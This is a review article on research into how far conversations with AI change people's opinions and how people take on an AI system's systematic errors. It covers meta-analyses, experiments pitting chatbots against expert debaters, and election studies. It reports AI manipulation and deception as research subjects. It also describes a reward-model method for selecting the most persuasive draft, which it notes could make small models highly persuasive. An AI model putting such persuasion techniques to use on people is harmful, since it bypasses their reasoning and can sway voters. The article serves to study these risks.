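# How easily people are persuaded by AI, and how quickly they take over its biases

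## What does it mean to be persuaded by an AI or to take over its bias?

Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists study how artificial intelligence (AI) influences what people think. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as the models behind chatbots. Some researchers measure how much a conversation with such a model changes a person's opinion on, say, a tax or a vaccine. Others test whether people who work with an AI system that has a consistent flaw start making the same mistakes. These two kinds of study measure different things, and it is easy to mistake a number from one for a number from the other.

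### Argument and exposure

A trainee might sort tissue samples with the help of diagnostic software. A sample is positive for a disease if it has more dark cells than light ones. The software shows a label, "positive" or "negative", above each image. The labels are right for almost every kind of sample, but the software always labels samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones "positive", even though they are negative. The experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used nearly the same set-up.

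The software could influence the trainee by argument or by exposure. Suppose it includes a chatbot, which writes that borderline samples should count as positive because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, and adds some figures. The trainee can accept or reject these reasons. With exposure, the software gives no reasons and just labels one 40/60 sample after another "positive", until such samples begin to look positive to the trainee.

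A single chatbot answer can influence someone through argument and exposure at once, so the line between them isn't sharp. The distinction still matters because the trainee can check an argument claim by claim, but can check for the effect of exposure only by looking for a pattern across many cases. Exposure also doesn't require using an AI system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) notes that people passively take in AI-generated images on social media and news sites, and cites an estimate of 15 billion such images in circulation.

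### Persuasion and manipulation

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, which can be strong or weak. Persuasion is an attempt to change attitudes, but researchers use the term differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as the harmful part of it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call Simon's kind of persuasion "rational persuasion".

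The broad usage suits the experiments better because a rating scale can show that someone moved from 40 to 55, but not whether good evidence or a trick caused the change. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, even though they study manipulation.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that the target does not fully know or understand what is going on. If the chatbot gives the trainee accurate figures on missed cases, that is rational persuasion. If it hints that colleagues will think the trainee careless, it may be manipulating the trainee without saying anything false. If it invents a study, that is deception. Akbulut and colleagues class deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They distinguish manipulation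 from coercion, which forcibly removes options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

"Deliberate" is an awkward word for software, so Akbulut and colleagues count the manipulative cues in the model's messages. They measure changes in belief and behaviour separately from the cues, since a model can use many of them without changing either.

### What a persuasive effect of 12 points means

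In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to an AI that argues for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A control group has a conversation about something neutral. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards. If the group that talked to the persuasive AI ends at 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 points.

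A control group is needed because people's answers drift for many reasons, including simply being asked twice. The meaning of the result also depends on what the control group does. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side. The reported effects are therefore what a conversation with the AI adds to one-sided reading, and they cannot be compared directly with effects measured against neutral small talk.

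A 12-point effect is an average shift in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Suppose that everyone in a group of 100 moves from 60 to 72, while a matching control group doesn't change. The effect is 12 points, but nobody has changed sides, because they all agreed to begin with. If instead 20 people move from 20 to 80 and the other 80 don't change, the average also rises by 12 points, but a fifth of the group has gone from opposing the statement to supporting it.

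Real data can look surprising for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average AI effect of about 14 points, yet 48% of the people who had opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. That 48% is not adjusted for a control group. Among opponents who talked to human persuaders, the share was 24% to 34%. Many people are close enough to the middle of the scale that a modest shift moves them from opposition to support. For others, the same shift means little. Simon compares a ten-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

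The standardised effect, *d*, allows comparison between studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a 12-point effect is a *d* of 0.4.

### Bias, compliance and inheritance

AI bias means a systematic error in an AI system's outputs. It need not concern race, sex or any other social category, although it can. Say the trainee's software labels 60 samples, of which 30 are truly positive, and wrongly marks ten negative samples as positive, all ten of the 40/60 kind. A rival program also makes ten mistakes, but scattered at random, five in each direction. Both are right 83% of the time. Glickman and Sharot use a measure that separates them, the share of answers in one category minus the true share:

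bias = (number of "positive" answers ÷ number of samples) − true share of positives

This gives 40/60 − 30/60, or about 0.17, for the trainee's software and zero for the rival. The difference matters to anyone working with these programs because people can learn the pattern in a regular error.

The trainee who calls a 40/60 sample positive with the label on the screen is complying, perhaps out of trust, haste or reluctance to contradict the software. If the trainee makes the same mistake next week with the software switched off, the bias has been inherited. Researchers therefore have to test for inherited bias without the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), for instance, participants classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 more alone. Researchers also need a comparison group that never had the AI's help, because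 40/60 samples are harder than most and some people will get them wrong unaided.

Glickman and Sharot looked for learning while people were still using the AI. Their participants judged each item, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about 33% of the time, which is compliance. Their first answers are better evidence of learning, because people gave them before seeing the AI's answer on that item. If these drift toward the AI's error over the session, earlier exposure has changed how people judge. AI-induced bias is the bias in these first answers minus the same person's bias before using the AI. For example, a trainee who marks 52% of samples positive before using the AI, and 60% in first answers while working with it, has an AI-induced bias of 8 percentage points.

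Asking people how much they trust an AI does not show how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Someone may distrust a system and still rely on it. The review defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. If a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

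### How much weight people give to advice

For judgements that come as numbers, psychologists have a finer measure. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and makes a final estimate. The final answer is then treated as a mixture:

final = *w* × own answer + (1 − *w*) × AI answer

Here *w* is the weight people give their own view. Suppose the trainee correctly estimates that 40% of a sample's cells are dark, and the software estimates 70%. With *w* = 0.6, the trainee's final estimate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52%. Although the trainee gave the software's estimate less weight than their own, the result is above the 50% cutoff, so a negative sample now counts as positive.

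Published studies usually report 1 − *w*, the weight a person gives to the advice, and call it "weight on advice". In the example it is (52 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually give advice from other people a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, though they would generally be more accurate with a weight of 0.5.

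The formula's main limitation here is that it takes the person's own answer as given, while inherited bias is a change in that answer. If the trainee's unaided estimate for such samples gradually rises from 40 to 46 over a month, the weight on advice can stay at 0.4 throughout and not reflect the change.

### Earlier research on machine advice

Long before chatbots, aviation researchers worried about crews who stopped checking their instruments because a computer was monitoring the readings. They called this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it (an omission error) or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine (a commission error).

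*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early demonstration. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges in front of them were always accurate. The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors well. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still responded correctly more often than those without it (about 89 times, against 84).

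The same tendency appears in medicine. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%. More recently, a randomised study summarised in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found automation bias in physicians who used a large language model. Fluent, confident prose could plausibly cause more of this bias than a gauge or an alert would, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

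Logg and colleagues tested whether people prefer advice from a machine. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so *d* was 0.42. Logg and colleagues called this pattern algorithm appreciation and also found it in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

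Four years earlier, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported what looks like the opposite. In five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The model's forecasts were better in every study. Yet people who had watched the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but stayed about as confident in the human after seeing larger errors.

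Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no track record mostly chose the algorithm. They add that later papers have often cited those studies as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, a claim the original work never made. People seem to favor an algorithm at first and then turn away from it after seeing it make mistakes.

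These experiments weren't designed to test whether people inherit an AI's bias, although appreciation suggests that people will absorb its errors and aversion suggests that they will notice the errors and stop using it. Skitka counted responses while the aid was running, and the same students might have read their gauges perfectly well once it was off. The advice in the weight-guessing experiment was almost exactly right, so there was no error to pick up. Participants in the aversion studies saw the true outcome after each practice forecast, which made the model's mistakes plain, whereas a trainee sorting tissue samples may wait months for a correction or never get one. People can also stop using a tool and keep what they learned from it, so the trainee could give up on the software and go on seeing disease in every 40/60 sample. In 2023, Vicente and Matute still described the inheritance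 of AI bias as unexplored.

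## How far can a conversation with an AI change someone's opinion?

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people had a text conversation of about 15 minutes with a recent large language model that was instructed to argue for a policy. Their agreement with the policy rose by roughly 13 points on average. The AI systems were also more persuasive than every group of humans they were compared with, including former world debating champions. About a year earlier, most of the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive.

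### Early comparisons with humans

In 2023 Huang and Wang published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants in total. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour about equally, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools the seven experiments available by May 2025 that compared a language model directly with human persuaders and reported enough data to compute an effect. Together they had 17,422 participants and made 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, and the data were compatible with values from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale where individual scores have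 a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference would be about 0.6 points.

That average combines very different experiments. Five of the 12 comparisons used OpenAI's early models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message rather than having a conversation. Some researchers only asked readers how effective a message seemed, which can overstate how far it changes minds. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When they analysed model, format and topic together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 results are too few to trust an analysis with that many factors. The finding that AI and humans were about equally persuasive was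 a fair summary of what researchers had tested by then, but it was weak evidence about newer models in long conversations.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

Finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive also means little if the humans weren't trying. In most earlier experiments, people earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for persuading successfully.

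In one experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and rewards for correct ones. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, who was either another survey participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help them.

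Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Both figures flatter the persuaders, because people would have picked many of those answers anyway. The quiz takers who worked alone make it possible to separate out the persuader's influence:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% |
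| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the human persuaders' arguments did. People still got most of these questions right.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no such difference.

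The results also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, quiz takers followed the AI 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. DeepSeek was clearly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first because Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the earlier experiment.

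A quiz has an advantage over an opinion survey because people have money at stake in their answers. But persuading someone to change a guess about a trivia question doesn't show that they would give up a political conviction. The human persuaders were also survey workers with no special skill.

### Experts with time to prepare

Hackenburg and colleagues designed four experiments to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. They ran them between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. The first three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations.

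In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten British policy issues. They then exchanged live text messages online with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information.

The researchers recruited four groups of people and later coached one of the groups. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over that group, both in points.

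| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
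| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 of practice in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns add up to the AI's own effect, about 13 points in the pooled data and about 14 in the first two experiments alone.

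The tournament winners came from a separate contest in which 1,154 survey workers competed over four rounds and three weeks. Only the most persuasive advanced, and roughly the top tenth were invited to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had competed for nine years on average. Four had been world champions. The debaters also voted for the policy positions they thought they could argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations trying to persuade strangers.

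Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople. But even the best group was about 4 points behind the AI.

A few individuals might match the AI even if the group average doesn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 below the AI's. Individual estimates are noisy because each person held a limited number of conversations, so the method adjusts extreme ones toward the group average. Without that correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If the humans had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly higher by chance.

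The coaching was meant to help the debaters learn from the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their earlier conversations. They could see how far each conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching made their messages 19% longer and led them to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, and the uncertainty range (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

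AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Part of this difference may be because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale. The large lead among opponents is consistent with AI winning over nearly half of them. AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

These results may not fully carry over to other settings. The participants had chosen to take part in paid online studies, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. Many participants came back for several sessions, though AI also had the lead in their first. The persuaders were strangers to them, not friends or doctors they already knew. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the website blocked copying and pasting and prevented persuaders from typing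 until their partner had replied, and both rules slowed the humans down.

Everyone also had to type, although debaters normally speak. Voice and presence might count for more in a courtroom or on a doorstep. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two recent studies that give some reason to doubt this. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and the other found that skilled, non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

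### From ratings to money

Nothing is at stake in an attitude rating, so participants might change theirs out of politeness, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. A small part of the AI's effect remained at follow-ups five to ten months later, which suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation. The fourth experiment is a more direct check because it measured what people did with money.

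After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

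The share of participants who donated was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was about 13 pence larger. This suggests that AI can change what people do as well as the ratings they give. The result might differ with larger sums, because participants were giving away part of a pound they had only just received. The canvassers also couldn't speak to participants aloud or meet them in person.

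### Chatbots and campaign videos

Political campaigns mostly buy advertisements and seldom get fifteen minutes with a voter, so a campaign considering a chatbot would want to know how it compares with a video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this with 12,988 people in August 2025, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They measured the percentage of people who supported a position afterwards, so their results are not directly comparable with the 13 points above.

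One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favour, which raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with four AI models raised support by 20.3 points on average.

On the second issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault meant that participants saw a blank screen instead of the human video. Chen and colleagues therefore used a result from an earlier experiment, in which a video against the increase had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between the two sets of participants, they estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI models. The AI models had the larger effect with or without the adjustment, but the adjustment widened the gap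 from 3.9 points to 7.7.

The two formats are also unequal. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can fit into a minute, and it could respond to objections. But a video works on people who would never agree to a chat. The format can't fully explain the result, because the earlier experiment used a very similar set-up with older models and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Better models are a likely reason for the change.

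In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, and this time each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. These overall estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues, and an earlier Claude model had also ranked first in August. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. Only people who opposed that position heard those arguments, so the difference could be due to either the arguments or the people who heard them.

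### Voters before three elections

A view on college fees may be easier to change than a preference between two presidential candidates. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study.

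In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that when the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Waldron also reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump, but Gabriela Czarnek, one of the study's authors, gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Chatbots that argued for the participant's own candidate strengthened support only slightly.

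These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, but larger than those political scientists usually see. The shift toward Harris was about four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

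In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot during the week before the April 2025 election. It argued for either the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, and people who had opposed its candidate moved about 10 points towards him. The result was similar in Poland, where 2,118 people took part in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. The chatbots there supported Rafał Trzaskowski, of the centrist Civic Coalition, or Karol Nawrocki, whom the right-wing Law and Justice party backed. Another experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced shifts of more than 10 points.

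Far fewer people changed how they planned to vote than changed their rating. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention after the conversation, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle explains the American result by saying that the chatbot makes people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing how they see their own. The reported intentions are also only survey answers. Vargiu and Nai point out that during a real campaign, people also hear from the other side and can simply ignore a chatbot.

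In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, Rand says the gap between countries arose because Americans already knew the candidates well after a long, heavily covered campaign, whereas Canadian campaigns start shortly before the vote. People who have already heard many arguments respond less to new ones. Lin and colleagues didn't vary how much people had heard, so this explanation is a conjecture, but Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern within one country. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more.

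## What makes an AI persuasive, and does it need the truth?

If people who know little about an issue are the easiest to persuade, an AI may persuade mainly by telling them things they haven't heard. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested this idea and several rival explanations in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the personal data it received. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, which averaged 9.4 points.

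| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.3 |
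| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

### Format, size and training

A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9. Conversations with the same models had effects about three points larger. But the AI can write far more than 200 words in a conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth.

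Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing power used in its main training. Size was most clearly linked to persuasion among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, where a tenfold increase added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers all use different post-training, the same increase added only 0.3 points (with a range from −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4o from March 2025 had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much bigger. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is probably the same size. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the gap between those two versions.

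The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. The method that worked uses a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, with the person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
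3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 drafts of every reply.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the winner.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that this method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's open model Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could use it to build highly persuasive models. A model that small can run on a laptop, but their experiment used a version of GPT-4o for the scoring, and that can't. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference to their persuasiveness.

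Each model also received one of eight instructions. The plainest was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Six others described a strategy: present facts and evidence, draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), tell stories, point out that other people agree, appeal to the person's moral values, or argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates. The eighth described all six strategies and let the model choose. The instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals were less persuasive than the plain instruction, at least as these models carried them out.

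### Personal data

Microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to personal data, added little to AI's persuasiveness in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, though many people worry that AI will make it far more powerful. The researchers tested three methods. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons. They trained others on conversations that came with this information and nine further items, such as age, ideology and party. They also built a reward model that used all of this information to choose between drafts. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

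In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by contrast, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. They had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes, either with each other or with GPT-4, and assigned everyone a side at random. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have the data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that chance could explain.

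Both numbers compare GPT-4 with humans, so neither isolates what the personal data added. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues first reported a significant difference in that comparison, but they had made a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the gain in odds at 49%, with a range from −3% to 128%, and write that the comparison can't establish any advantage from personal data. The result of the comparison with humans still holds.

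The corrected study therefore doesn't contradict the much larger one, and it was too small to detect a gain as small as the larger study found. On a five-point scale, 0.43 points out of 100 is less than 0.02, while Salvi and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's advantage over humans was uncertain by about 0.24 in either direction. Personal data could still have mattered more in their debates. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages. With so little room for evidence, choosing an argument to suit the person may matter more. Participants also had to defend a side themselves, which tended to harden their views in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data.

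A profile may add little because a chatbot without one can still respond to whatever the person writes. That can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring didn't help with single messages either, where the person writes nothing back. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe an experiment in which political messages adapted to people's demographics were no more persuasive than generic ones. They expected that stronger models or other methods might do better.

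### Counting claims

To find out why facts and evidence did best, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 of the 2025 conversations. Its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions called for facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

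The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence can also change the length, tone and structure of what a model writes, and any of these might make it more persuasive. The number of claims also doesn't always explain the gain in persuasion. The reward model added 2.3 points to the effect of the Llama models but only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. Claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion across all the conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models.

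In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a tougher test by making the AI take 92 seconds over a reply instead of less than one and write 55 words instead of 294. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation dropped by only six or seven points.

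Claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between the 13 human and AI conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 went with the same gain as going from 10 to 20. This may be why the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points when it made 25 fewer claims, and not by the 7.5 that a flat 0.30 per claim would predict. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

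All this makes the claim-density account plausible, but speed, length and number of claims all changed together in the slowed-down AI, so that comparison can't show which mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion than the number of words when they analysed the two together, which is some evidence that claims matter more than length. Speed is harder to rule out, because a person who gets 300 words in under a second may have less chance to think of objections than one who waits a minute and a half for 55. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with length and delay fixed, would help isolate their effect.

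The tie also doesn't quite fit the account. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but that was only about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. Perhaps the debaters got more out of each claim, or had strengths that counting claims doesn't measure.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might persuade them a little more. People might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. If the last explanation is right, it would help explain why personal data adds so little, since an AI that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work.

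Confident wording doesn't seem to explain AI's lead, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did. Providing information may also work better for changing opinions than for prompting action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Arguing back

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their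 minds more.

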